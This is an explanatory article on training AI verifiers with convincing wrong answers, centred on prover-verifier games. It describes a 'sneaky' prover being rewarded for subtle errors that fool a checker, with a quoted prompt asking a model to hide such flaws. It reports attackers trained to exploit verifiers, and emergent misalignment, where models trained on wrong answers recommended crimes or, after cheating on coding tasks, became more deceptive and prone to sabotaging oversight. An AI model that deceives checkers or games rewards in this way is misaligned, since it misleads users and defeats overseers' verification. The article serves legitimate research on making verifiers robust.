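# Sources of convincing wrong answers for training AI verifiers

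## What is a verifier, and why does training one need wrong answers?

A verifier is a machine-learning model that scores how likely a proposed solution to a problem is to be correct. Most current verifiers are language models, sometimes the same model that wrote the solution. Developers train verifiers on correct and incorrect solutions, but incorrect solutions with errors that take careful checking to notice are hard to obtain in large numbers. One well-known method, the prover-verifier game, trains a language model to write such solutions on purpose, often the same model that the developer also trains to be helpful. Developers can also collect a model's own mistakes, corrupt correct solutions by rule, pay people to insert errors, or train a separate model, which users never interact with, to write incorrect solutions.

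A verifier in this sense differs from a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics. Lean's core is a small piece of code, the kernel, which checks a proof for gaps against fixed logical axioms, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Nobody trains the kernel, and it checks only Lean code. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, as a paper with accompanying Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the code does not correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a valid solution, but the kernel's result covers only the code, so a person or a model still has to judge the paper.

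### Where developers use verifiers

One use of a verifier is to choose among several answers to the same question. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a language model write 100 solutions to each grade-school maths problem and returned the one a verifier scored highest. The gain was roughly what they would have expected from making the model 30 times larger.

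A verifier can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that outputs with a higher numerical reward become more likely. If every problem has a short numerical answer, a simple rule can supply the reward instead. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), models trained on such problems had average scores between 28.67 and 30.45 whichever verifier graded them, but on problems with complex answers the choice of verifier made a large difference. Proofs have no final answer to compare, so in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored, then used its score as the reward for a model that writes proofs. Their final model both writes and checks proofs. On the hardest problems, it starts from 64 candidate proofs, writes 64 analyses of each, and revises the best until one passes all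 64 checks or it reaches the limit on rounds. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition this way.

Verifiers also review finished work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) a day. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one verifier for both training and review. Over-sensitivity is acceptable in a verifier that supplies rewards, but programmers soon learn to ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms.

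Mathematical proof is probably the best place to see how far verifiers have got. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 proofs written by language models at undergraduate and doctoral level, had experts with PhD-level training judge each one, and asked leading general-purpose models to do the same. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but accepted only 78.9% of the valid ones. Newer models have since appeared and may do better. Kong and colleagues also trained a dedicated verifier on about 2,000 expert judgments, ran it eight times on each proof, and accepted a proof only if all eight runs did. The model they started from had rejected just 38.7% of the invalid proofs in the main test, but the trained verifier clearly beat GPT-5.5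 on a separate held-out set. That is fairly good evidence that training on well-chosen flawed solutions improves a verifier in ways that general ability does not.

### How training works

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses school math problems like this one. John takes three exams. The first takes 45 minutes, the second takes twice as long, and all three together take 3 hours. How long does the third exam take? The second takes 90 minutes, so the first two take 135 minutes together, and the third takes 180 − 135 = 45 minutes. This known answer is the ground truth, a trusted reference that a developer can use to mark any proposed solution right or wrong.

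Cobbe and colleagues briefly train one model, the generator, to solve problems of this kind, then sample 100 solutions from it for each training problem. They mark each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and train the verifier to predict the mark. Marking this way takes little effort but is imperfect. A solution that argued that the third exam must be as long as the first, and is therefore 45 minutes, would be marked correct even though its reasoning is baseless. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge such false positives.

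Other kinds of ground truth take more work or apply more narrowly. Test suites can check code. Kong and colleagues had experts read each proof to the end and find the first error that invalidates it, because early slips in model-written proofs are often harmless. The training labels for *LeanPRM* (2026), a verifier for proofs in ordinary language, are instead based on Lean and cover 10,264 proofs step by step.

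Many verifiers then learn from pairs. Write V(x, z) for the score that the verifier gives to solution z of problem x, and let the margin m be the score of a correct solution minus the score of an incorrect one. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, set out the standard training loss for such a pair:

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The loss is small when the correct solution scores far above the incorrect one and large when the incorrect one scores higher. Kirchner and colleagues use the same comparison, with an extra term that keeps the scores centred near zero.

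Training a verifier requires wrong answers because the loss has no margin to compute without an incorrect solution. A verifier trained on single solutions, all of them correct, could give everything a high score and never incur a penalty. Training a model to solve problems does not reliably teach it to spot errors either. Shao and colleagues observed that models trained only to reach correct final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. Too many wrong answers, however, can bias a verifier towards rejection. Most of the proofs that Kong and colleagues sent to their experts were flawed, so they repaired some of them and added about 1,200 correct proofs to the training set.

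### Easy wrong answers and surface cues

Absurd wrong answers help at the very start of training, when the verifier cannot yet tell right from wrong, but they soon stop being useful. Suppose a solution to the exam problem concludes that the third exam took 420 minutes. That is longer than all three exams together, so a verifier can reject it without following a single step. If the verifier already scores the correct solution 5 points higher, the loss on the pair is about 0.007. The size of the loss's slope, which determines how strongly the pair affects the verifier's weights, is also about 0.007. If a subtler wrong solution scores the same as the correct one, the margin is 0, the loss is 0.69 and the slope is 0.5, so that pair affects the weights about 75 times as strongly.

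When collecting data, Kong and colleagues ran an existing model over each candidate proof several times, discarded the proofs that were trivial to judge, and kept the plausible ones on which the model's verdicts varied. Shao and colleagues likewise consider a proof valuable new training data if the verifier may miss its flaws on a single attempt.

A more troublesome failure occurs when the wrong answers differ from the right ones in a way unrelated to correctness. Suppose every correct solution to the exam problem in the training data puts one step on each line, while the incorrect ones ramble. A verifier can then separate them by layout. Layout here is a surface cue, a feature of style or format that happens to go with correctness in the training data. Wrong answers that would have been hard to reject on their content become easy to reject, so the margins are wide, the slope is close to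 zero, and training gives the verifier little push to check the arithmetic. Kirchner and colleagues describe the same danger in their set-up, where correct and incorrect solutions come mostly from a model under two different instructions and may develop two recognisable formats.

Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with the pairwise loss and tested it on pairs of answers of graded difficulty. It picked the better answer in 91.3% of the easy pairs and 41.3% of the hard ones, where guessing would get 50%. They attribute the drop to reliance on surface features such as length and formatting. Giving less weight to training pairs on which the model relied on such features raised the hard score to 50.0%, which is still chance level. Their model learned general human preferences rather than correctness, so the numbers may not apply to verifiers of mathematics. The pattern seems to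 hold there too, since in *VeriGate* (2026) the wrong maths solutions that a step-by-step verifier scored highly were generally longer than the other wrong solutions, in both words and number of steps.

Cobbe and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in 2021. A small verifier paired with a large generator worked better than the reverse, which led them to suspect that their verifiers often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics". When they gave the verifier more solutions to choose from, results improved up to about 400 solutions and then declined. They attributed the decline to the growing chance of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly, even though nobody had trained the generator to deceive.

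Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model for wrong solutions that scored well. One of these, for the exam problem, put the third exam at 33 minutes. It gave 45 + 90 as 110, 3 × 60 as 150, and 150 − 110 as 33. Its steps were neatly ordered, and despite the three errors it got a high score from a verifier that had so far been trained only on ordinary solutions, right and wrong, from the original model.

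### Five sources of flawed solutions

Kirchner and colleagues use "prover" for a model that writes solutions for a verifier to judge. In their prover-verifier game, a single prover is instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution and the game repeats, a procedure they call checkability training. A sneaky prover better than the one that produced the 33 might claim that John took two 15-minute breaks between exams, which leaves 150 minutes of exam time, and then calculate 150 − 135 = 15. The arithmetic is right, but the problem never states that John took these breaks, so the verifier has to go back to the question to find the error.

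A separate-weight adversary, a model trained to produce flawed solutions, could write exactly the same sentence. It differs from the sneaky role in that its weights never become part of the model that the public uses.

Natural errors are the mistakes a model makes while trying to answer correctly, and Cobbe and colleagues used only these. For example, a model might leave out the first exam, subtract only the second, and answer 180 − 90 = 90. Natural errors take almost no effort to collect, but they include only the mistakes the model happens to make.

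Procedural corruption turns a correct solution into a wrong one by a fixed rule. A program could replace the sum 135 with 125 and recompute what follows, giving 180 − 125 = 55. It can do this millions of times and record exactly where each error is, but a verifier might catch such an error just by redoing one addition.

In tampering, a person inserts a subtle error into a model's answer. An editor might change the answer so that "twice as long" means one and a half times as long. The second exam then takes 67.5 minutes, the first two together take 112.5, and the third also takes 67.5. The arithmetic is again correct, and the error is in the interpretation of one phrase.

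Two considerations bear on the choice between these sources. One is how robust a verifier each of them yields. Kirchner and colleagues define two ideal properties, borrowed from the theory of interactive proofs:

- Completeness: for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: for every problem, the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any adversary of the same model class can produce.

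A verifier must accept correct solutions as well as reject wrong ones, since one that rejected everything would be perfectly sound but useless. No neural network does either perfectly. In practice, researchers measure how often the verifier accepts wrong solutions from an adversary with a limited amount of training, or how much training the adversary needs before it succeeds. A verifier trained on wrong answers from only one source may reliably reject the wrong answers 90 and 55 but still accept 15, which is also wrong.

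Methods also differ in whether they reward the deployed model for deceiving. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the helpful and sneaky provers are one language model with two prompts, so a developer who released the helpful prover would be releasing weights that were also rewarded for producing convincing wrong answers. There is some basis for concern, since researchers have found that training a model on bad outputs in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others, which they call emergent misalignment. Natural errors, procedural corruption and tampering don't reward any model for deceiving. If the adversary has separate weights, the developer still trains a model to deceive, but can keep it away from users or delete it once the verifier is finished.

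## What does a trained sneaky prover give the verifier?

A trained sneaky prover supplies wrong solutions aimed at whatever the current verifier mistakenly accepts. When the verifier improves, the developer retrains the prover to get new wrong solutions aimed at the mistakes that remain. The theoretical case for this is good, though real language models meet its assumptions only loosely. The main evidence that it works is a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues on grade-school maths, using models from the GPT-4 family.

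### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues took an existing set of grade-school problems, generated 100,000 more with ChatGPT, and split the combined set in half. The verifier trains on one half and the prover on the other. Each round has four steps.

1. Gather solutions for the verifier. In round 0 they all come from the original model, which sees a few worked examples and tries to answer correctly. In later rounds, solutions from earlier rounds' provers replace part of this set, and each prover contributes as many correct solutions as wrong ones.
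2. Train a verifier on these solutions.
3. Train a prover by reinforcement learning, with the verifier's score in its reward. For each problem, chance decides whether the prompt asks for the helpful role or the sneaky one.
4. Stop when the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful role's correct ones, add the new solutions to the pool, and begin again.

Both models return to their original weights at the start of every round, and the verifier gets the same amount of training each time, so only the pool of solutions changes. If the verifier from round 4 is harder to fool than the one from round 0, which saw only natural errors, the difference must come from the solutions. The later pools contain new solutions from both the helpful and sneaky roles, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the sneaky ones. OpenAI, where the work was done, says the game ends when the sneaky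 prover can no longer convince the verifier.

The verifier trains on pairs, with this loss:

loss = −log σ(m) + λ · V(x, z)²

The first term is the standard pairwise loss. It depends only on the margin m between the two scores, so the verifier could add 10 to every score on one problem without changing it. The second term, with weight λ, penalises scores far from zero and so removes that freedom. (The paper prints the first term without its minus sign, which must be a slip, since minimising it would then teach the verifier to prefer wrong solutions.)

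The prompt for both roles describes a chatbot that helps a user learn grade-school maths. The sneaky version adds a "dishonest mode" but gives a harmless reason for it: "As an additional study aid, you should introduce a subtle flaw". The instructions say that the model must not point out the flaw, and that a flaw that is too obvious or doesn't change the answer will bring negative feedback. A model that follows these instructions is in a sense doing what its user asked, which is relevant to how much the training might harm a model meant for deployment.

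Kirchner and colleagues got their best results with a reward they call signed relative convincingness (SRC). The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role, and V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the batch average. The reward R is then:

R = c · h · V′ if V′ is above 0

R = −1 otherwise

Here c is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and h is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. A sneaky solution that scores above average earns the amount by which it beats the average if it is wrong, and loses that amount if it is correct. Any solution that scores at or below the average loses 1, whether or not it is correct.

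They also tried a correctness-gated convincingness (CGC) reward, which equals the verifier's score V if the solution's correctness fits the role and −2 if it does not. To see the difference, suppose the sneaky prover writes four solutions to the problem about John's three exams, where the correct answer is 45 minutes, and the verifier gives them the made-up scores below. Their average is 1.5.

| Sneaky prover's answer | V | V′ | SRC reward | CGC reward |
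|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes (wrong, subtle) | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 45 minutes (correct) | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 33 minutes (wrong, careless) | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 420 minutes (wrong, absurd) | −1 | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |

Both rewards favour subtle wrong answers. Under CGC, however, even an absurd wrong answer earns a higher reward than a correct one, so the prover has an incentive to start giving wrong answers immediately, even unconvincing ones. Under SRC, a plausible correct solution earns a higher reward than an unconvincing wrong one, so the prover has an incentive to stay plausible while it learns to be wrong. Kirchner and colleagues designed SRC to put convincingness ahead of playing the assigned role, and they did find that the sneaky prover's accuracy collapsed faster under CGC while its scores rose more slowly.

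### Why the adversary should respond to the verifier

A verifier is sound if it rejects every wrong solution an adversary could write. It could reject a million wrong solutions in training and accept the next one, so no fixed set of them can establish soundness. Prover-verifier games try to get around this by rewarding an adversary for finding wrong solutions that the verifier still accepts.

The idea comes from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). In their version, the verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover tries to get a "yes" whatever the truth. Much of the paper is about who should choose a strategy first, because the wrong order can keep the verifier from learning to check answers. If the prover commits first, any informative message will help the verifier say "no" when "no" is right, so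 the prover's best plan is to send uninformative messages. If the verifier knows the question before it chooses a strategy, it can settle on the right answer to that question and learn nothing about checking. If both choose at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores the prover.

In the order that works, the verifier commits to a strategy first, before it knows the question, expecting the prover to find its best reply. A stable outcome of a game where one player commits first is a Stackelberg equilibrium, and this one is called verifier-leading because the verifier moves first. Anil and colleagues considered eight orderings. In only two is reaching an equilibrium both necessary and sufficient for a complete and sound verifier, and the verifier leads in both.

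Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar result (Theorem 1) for written solutions with many possible answers. They assume that the prover always earns more reward for a solution that fits its role than for one that does not, and that among solutions that fit, a higher verifier score earns more reward. Under these assumptions, a verifier-leading equilibrium is equivalent to completeness and soundness together.

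One direction of the proof shows that if the verifier is complete and sound, neither the provers nor the verifier can do better by changing strategy. The helpful prover already gets the highest possible score for correct solutions. The sneaky prover scores zero for every wrong solution and would score even lower for a correct one. The verifier already makes no errors.

The other direction shows what the sneaky prover contributes. At equilibrium, the verifier's loss must be zero, because it could have chosen to judge perfectly and have zero loss whatever the provers did. Suppose it still gives some wrong solution z′ a score above zero. The sneaky prover cannot be writing z′, or the verifier's loss would be positive. But switching to z′ would increase the sneaky prover's reward, so it is not playing its best reply, which contradicts equilibrium. The verifier must therefore give every wrong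 solution a score of zero.

This last step works only if the adversary can find z′ and is rewarded for writing it. Natural errors collected in advance may not include z′, because the model that made them was not rewarded for finding it.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tests an adversary that adapts to its verifier in a small experiment on 40 tasks. At each step, a search procedure proposed 16 changes to a program and moved to the one that the verifier scored highest. Against a frozen learned verifier, the search took only about 15 steps to reach programs that the verifier permanently overrated, and their true quality stayed at 0.178. With the verifier corrected every round, true quality reached 0.297 after 250 steps and was still rising. With a sound verifier, the same search reached 0.869, so correction closed only about a sixth of the gap. The learned verifier was a simple model, and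 better training data could not make up for that.

An untrained adversary's low success rate is weaker evidence of a verifier's soundness than it looks. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the language model Sonnet 4.6 argued for wrong answers to hard science questions, and a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, acted as verifier. The verifier accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. When the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, the number rose to 18. The paper presents these as rates for two particular strategies, not as an estimate of soundness against every prover that might adapt.

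### Where real models depart from the theorem

Theorem 1 allows the prover to be any function from problems to solutions. A language model can represent far fewer functions, and its outputs are partly random, so it may never write z′ even when z′ would be rewarded. Kirchner and colleagues accept part of this limit on purpose. They ask for soundness only against adversaries of the same model class as the helpful prover, because they want to decide whether to trust a system of known size and training. A verifier that meets this standard could still accept wrong solutions from a stronger model or a person.

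The proof also assumes that the available verifiers include a perfect judge, which is strange when the verifier has a thousandth of the prover's computing power. It changes the sneaky prover's behaviour while leaving the helpful prover's alone, which is impossible when one network plays both roles under different prompts. Kirchner and colleagues saw the helpful role's accuracy fall towards the end of each round and suspected that the shared weights were the cause. Their preferred reward, SRC, also breaks the theorem's conditions. In the table above, it gives the absurd wrong answer a lower reward than the correct one, although the wrong answer is the one that fits the sneaky role. Finally, alternately training two neural networks is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium, and Kirchner and colleagues hope only for an approximate, local one.

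Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Neural Interactive Proofs*. They studied the game of Anil and colleagues, whose guarantee covers verifiers that never accept a false claim. Practical verifiers make some errors, which the standard theory of interactive proofs allows. They prove that once the verifier may randomise and make errors, a verifier-leading equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. In their counterexample, one of four possible inputs can be much more common than the others. The verifier minimises its average loss, so it leans towards accepting to get the common input right, and therefore accepts false claims.

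Their remedy is to train the verifier on its worst case instead of its average, which they admit is hard. Kirchner and colleagues also train on an average, so their verifier could do well overall and still nearly always accept a few kinds of wrong solution. Theorem 1 is best read as a reason to try the method, and experiments are needed to show whether it makes verifiers robust.

### How hard the verifier became to fool

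In each successive round of the game, the sneaky role needed more training steps before its wrong solutions scored as well as the helpful role's correct ones. The verifier may have been improving, or the two roles may have been interfering with each other inside one network. To find out, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers that played only the sneaky role and shared no weights with the helpful one. They set these provers against verifiers from five rounds and counted the reinforcement learning steps each prover needed to find an exploit.

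There were three kinds of attacker, distinguished by their rewards:

- The SRC attacker had the same reward as in the original game.
- The CGC attacker had the correctness-gated reward, which those verifiers had not faced in training.
- The Goodharting attacker earned the verifier's score and nothing else. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

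An SRC or CGC attacker succeeded when 95% of its solutions were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. A Goodharting attacker was not instructed to be wrong, so it succeeded when optimizing for the score pushed its accuracy below 20%.

All three kinds of attacker generally needed more steps to exploit verifiers from later rounds. Larger verifiers were also much harder to exploit. When the verifier had one hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, after round 0 no attacker found an exploit within 8,000 steps. When it had one thousandth, the SRC and Goodharting attackers kept succeeding until round 4.

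The result for the larger verifier is more persuasive than the result for the smaller one. The larger round 0 verifier, which learned only from natural errors, failed under attack, while later verifiers trained on the same number of solutions resisted it. For the smaller verifier, Kirchner and colleagues chose how much each earlier round should contribute to the training pool by checking whether robustness increased from round to round. Some of the increase they report at that size may therefore come from picking a setting that showed one. They used the same setting for other sizes without further tuning.

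All of these attackers are also trained in much the same way, by reinforcement learning from the same kind of starting model. Kirchner and colleagues did not try other standard attacks, such as automated searches for text that triggers a high score, and they call their tests far from complete. Iterative Goodharting, a variant of the game with no sneaky role, also made verifiers somewhat more robust, so the sneaky role may not account for all of the gain in robustness.

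Whether the game works depends on the verifier's size relative to the prover. Training went much the same way with verifiers given between about 10⁻³ and 10⁻² times the prover's pretraining compute, but became unstable at 10⁻⁴. At that size, one high-scoring solution to a problem about a father's age filled a paragraph with promises to define useful concepts and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that so small a model may be unable to check the work at all. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became good at maths, but its solutions were hard to follow and the verifier did not become more robust. They suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they allow that poor settings could explain both failures. If similarity is the cause, systems such as DeepSeekMath-V2, in which a single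 model both writes and checks proofs, could have the same problem.

A different test, balanced best-of-n, gives the verifier n/2 correct and n/2 wrong solutions to each problem and measures how often the one it scores highest is correct. Because the two groups are equal in size, a verifier that guessed would succeed half the time for any n, and the result does not depend on how often the prover is right. A larger n makes it more likely that the verifier will give some wrong solution a high score. Verifiers from later rounds did better.

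However, the improvement is harder to interpret than the attack results. Each round's solutions came from that round's helpful prover, so the prover changed along with the verifier. Later helpful provers write more clearly, and clearer solutions may be easier to judge. The test also covers natural errors rather than deceptive ones, because the wrong solutions were failed attempts at a correct answer.

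### What the later flaws look like

Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate short portions of the sneaky solutions for validity. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low. So the wrong solutions came to contain more sound reasoning, with the error confined to a smaller part, but GPT-4 could still find the error.

Their examples vary in quality. An early one, about how many glasses of lemonade remain unsold, drifts into discussing why a person might want to sell lemonade. One from round 3 concerns two flatmates painting 1,150 square feet of wall with paint that covers 400 square feet a gallon. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three. The later steps follow correctly from that error, and each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75. Another from round 3 makes an obvious error, counting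 the days from 1 November to 28 February as 28 − 11 = 14. Three rounds of the game did not reliably produce errors that take careful checking to find.

The evidence from people is weaker. Kirchner and colleagues showed sneaky solutions to ten paid reviewers, who had one minute for each, and the reviewers judged fewer of them correctly in later rounds. But the reviewers saw the solutions in order, starting with round 0, over a month. Tiredness or boredom alone could have caused the decline, while practice could have hidden part of a real effect. Kirchner and colleagues call this pilot study potentially flawed. Their main study was much better designed, with 75 reviewers, a 45-second limit and random assignment of solutions, but it tested solutions from the helpful role and its starting models, not sneaky ones. It is therefore still unclear whether errors that fool a small verifier also fool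 people.

### When the two roles write in different styles

If the helpful and sneaky roles settle into recognisable styles, the verifier can do well by using style to tell which role wrote a solution. It then never has to look for the flaw, so the sneaky prover's solutions don't teach it to find flaws.

Kirchner and colleagues tested for this by training a very small model, the discriminator, to tell which role had written a solution. They repeated this for versions of the prover saved every 400 training steps. They report an AUC, the probability that the discriminator ranks a random solution from one role above a random solution from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the discriminator does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the roles perfectly.

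With the SRC reward, the AUC was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. By then, solutions from the two roles were so alike that a small model could not separate them, so a verifier that still told right from wrong would have needed to use something other than superficial style.

With the CGC reward, the two roles remained easy to separate in every round. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to succeed also fell from round 1 to round 3, when it should have risen, and began to recover only from round 5. The made-up scores for the exam problem suggest why. CGC rewards the sneaky prover for any wrong answer, so it can move quickly to a distinctive way of being wrong, while SRC penalises it for straying from answers the verifier rates as plausible. Kirchner and colleagues propose a similar hypothesis and note that they may have tuned CGC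 poorly. The comparison covers only two rewards, so it supports the hypothesis but does not settle it.

Anil and colleagues warned in 2021 that a verifier might learn to spot the prover's "tell" instead of checking its message. High accuracy during training is therefore a poor sign of success. Their solution was to freeze the verifier and keep training the prover, which would then drop the tell if that helped it convince the verifier.

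The paper tested this on small images that each contain a red or a blue plus sign. The verifier sees only part of the image and relies on the prover to point to the right place. A verifier trained against a prover that always argued for the same colour scored 1.0 after it was frozen, while one trained with a fully cooperative prover scored 0.0. The paper labels these scores precision, but the second verifier also had perfect recall, which is impossible at zero precision. Elsewhere the paper calls the measure specificity, the share of false claims rejected, which fits the results because the second verifier had learned to believe whatever the prover told it. Kirchner and colleagues run essentially the same test on a larger scale with their fresh attackers.

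### Attempts to repeat the result

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) contains the closest reproduction, which it uses as a baseline for its own variant of the game. Kim and Lee used openly available models, with Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier, on 16,000 grade-school problems. Training was too slow at first, so they gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. It then no longer had to solve each problem to know which answer to avoid. They also rescaled the verifier's scores, used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and wrote a blunter prompt that states deception as the goal.

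As in 2024, the helpful role's accuracy rose and then fell within a round. In round 4 the sneaky role failed to match the helpful role's scores after eight passes through the data, and Kim and Lee stopped there. Either a robust verifier or a weak attacker could explain this result. They did not train fresh attackers to find out which, and they did not test people. The finished helpful prover solved 22.3% of the test problems, against 57.0% for the same model trained only to be correct. The gap in 2024 was much smaller, at 60% against 80%. Kim and Lee suspect that part of the loss arose because their prover had no space to reason before it wrote its solution. Their verifier also had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, which made it much larger, relative to the prover, than the verifiers for which the 2024 game worked best.

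Hammond and Adam-Day applied the idea to code. GPT-4o acted as prover, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini acted as verifier and had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. GPT-4o-mini also made the wrong programs by inserting a subtle bug into human solutions, typically changing about seven characters, so the prover argued about flawed code it had not written. Like Kirchner and colleagues, they restarted both models from scratch in each of eight rounds, but they used past transcripts for training instead of reinforcement learning.

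Every version of the game that Hammond and Adam-Day tried did modestly better than a verifier trained alone. The best, in which the verifier could question the prover over several messages, improved accuracy by around 11%. Part of that advantage may reflect a badly trained baseline, because the solo verifier had learned to reject too much. When they fixed this by putting true labels into some of the training transcripts, the solo verifier's accuracy rose a great deal, while the accuracy of the games changed little. The fix also reduced how often every version, including the solo verifier, got the same program wrong on all ten attempts. They did not count the steps a new attacker would need, so the experiment does not test whether a sneaky prover makes the verifier harder to exploit, which is the most important claim here.

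## What does it cost to train a model you will deploy to write convincing wrong answers?

The five sources of flawed solutions differ in which model, if any, the developer updates towards writing wrong answers.

| Source | Model updated towards wrong answers | Do users get that model? |
|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game with one prover in both roles | The prover, whenever its prompt sets the sneaky role | Yes, if the developer releases the helpful prover |
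| Natural errors | None; the generator trains to answer correctly | No such model exists |
| Procedural corruption | None; a rule or program makes the errors | No such model exists |
| Tampering | None; people make the errors | No such model exists |
| Separate-weight adversary | The adversary | No |

The table covers only how a developer makes the flawed solutions. How the developer uses the verifier afterwards can also push a deployed model towards wrong answers. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover for the verifier's score alone, with no sneaky role, they trained it until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. A developer who collects only natural errors, then uses the resulting verifier to train the model that users will get, runs the same risk. Unlike in the sneaky role, where wrong answers are the goal, this would be an accident, and a developer with ground truth can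 notice it and stop.

### Reading a flawed solution and writing one

With all five sources, the verifier reads flawed solutions, and sometimes the verifier is part of the product. In DeepSeekMath-V2, one model both writes and checks proofs. Training a model to check wrong solutions should be much less risky than training it to write them, because the two kinds of training reward different things.

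A prover assigns a probability π(z | x, role) to each solution z that it might write for problem x. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the developer samples a solution, gives it a reward R, and moves the weights by a small multiple of

R · ∇ log π(z | x, role)

where ∇ log π is the direction that raises the log-probability of z fastest. (Kirchner and colleagues used a refinement of this rule, proximal policy optimisation, with a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model.) Take the flawed solution in which John has two 15-minute breaks that the problem never mentions. If it earns a reward of 2.5 in the sneaky role, the update makes the model more likely to invent those breaks again. Fine-tuning a model on a fixed set of wrong answers pushes in the same direction, with R equal to 1 for every answer in the set.

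The verifier receives the same solution as input, and its update lowers the score it gives the solution with the invented breaks. The verifier's loss doesn't include the probability of writing that solution. If one model both writes and verifies, the update still changes weights that its writing depends on, but it rewards the model for recognising the error. None of the studies discussed below trained a model as a verifier and then looked for bad behaviour elsewhere, so the argument that reading wrong solutions is safe relies on how the training works, not on a measurement.

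### Wrong answers can lead to bad behaviour elsewhere

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated topics. Their standard test uses eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and a second model judges what share of the answers are misaligned. That share depends heavily on the questions. The original rate was 20% on the eight selected questions but 6% on a wider set of 48, according to Nadaf (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The studies below use different questions and judges, so rates can safely be compared only within a study.

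Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on flawed maths can be harmful, even though a wrong answer about John's exams hurts nobody, while insecure code can hurt whoever runs it. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including maths, science, health and car maintenance. For each question it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked the resulting models 44 unrelated questions. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

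Training on wrong answers from any of the eight fields produced similar rates of misalignment, higher than training on insecure code did. Training on correct answers did not have this effect. When the researchers asked a model trained on wrong car maintenance advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its first three ideas were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

Training on subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. This is a concern for a prover-verifier game, which is meant to produce subtle errors. But part of the difference may come from the measurement. Wang and colleagues classed absurd or satirical answers as incoherent and resampled them, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of these answers.

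The experiment closest to a sneaky prover used reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues took o3-mini, a reasoning model, and had a grader reward it for inaccurate answers about health, law, car maintenance or code. Misalignment grew during training. A reward is a single number and conveys far less than thousands of complete wrong answers, which makes the result stronger. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the starting model already contains some representation of it. A version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the standard version. The experiment did not cover maths, and no model in it had a second role in which it was rewarded for correct answers.

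In the same paper, Wang and colleagues report that models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more prone to sabotage oversight, though not broadly misaligned. This may be more relevant to the sneaky role than the bank robberies are, since a model in the sneaky role is rewarded for getting past a checker.

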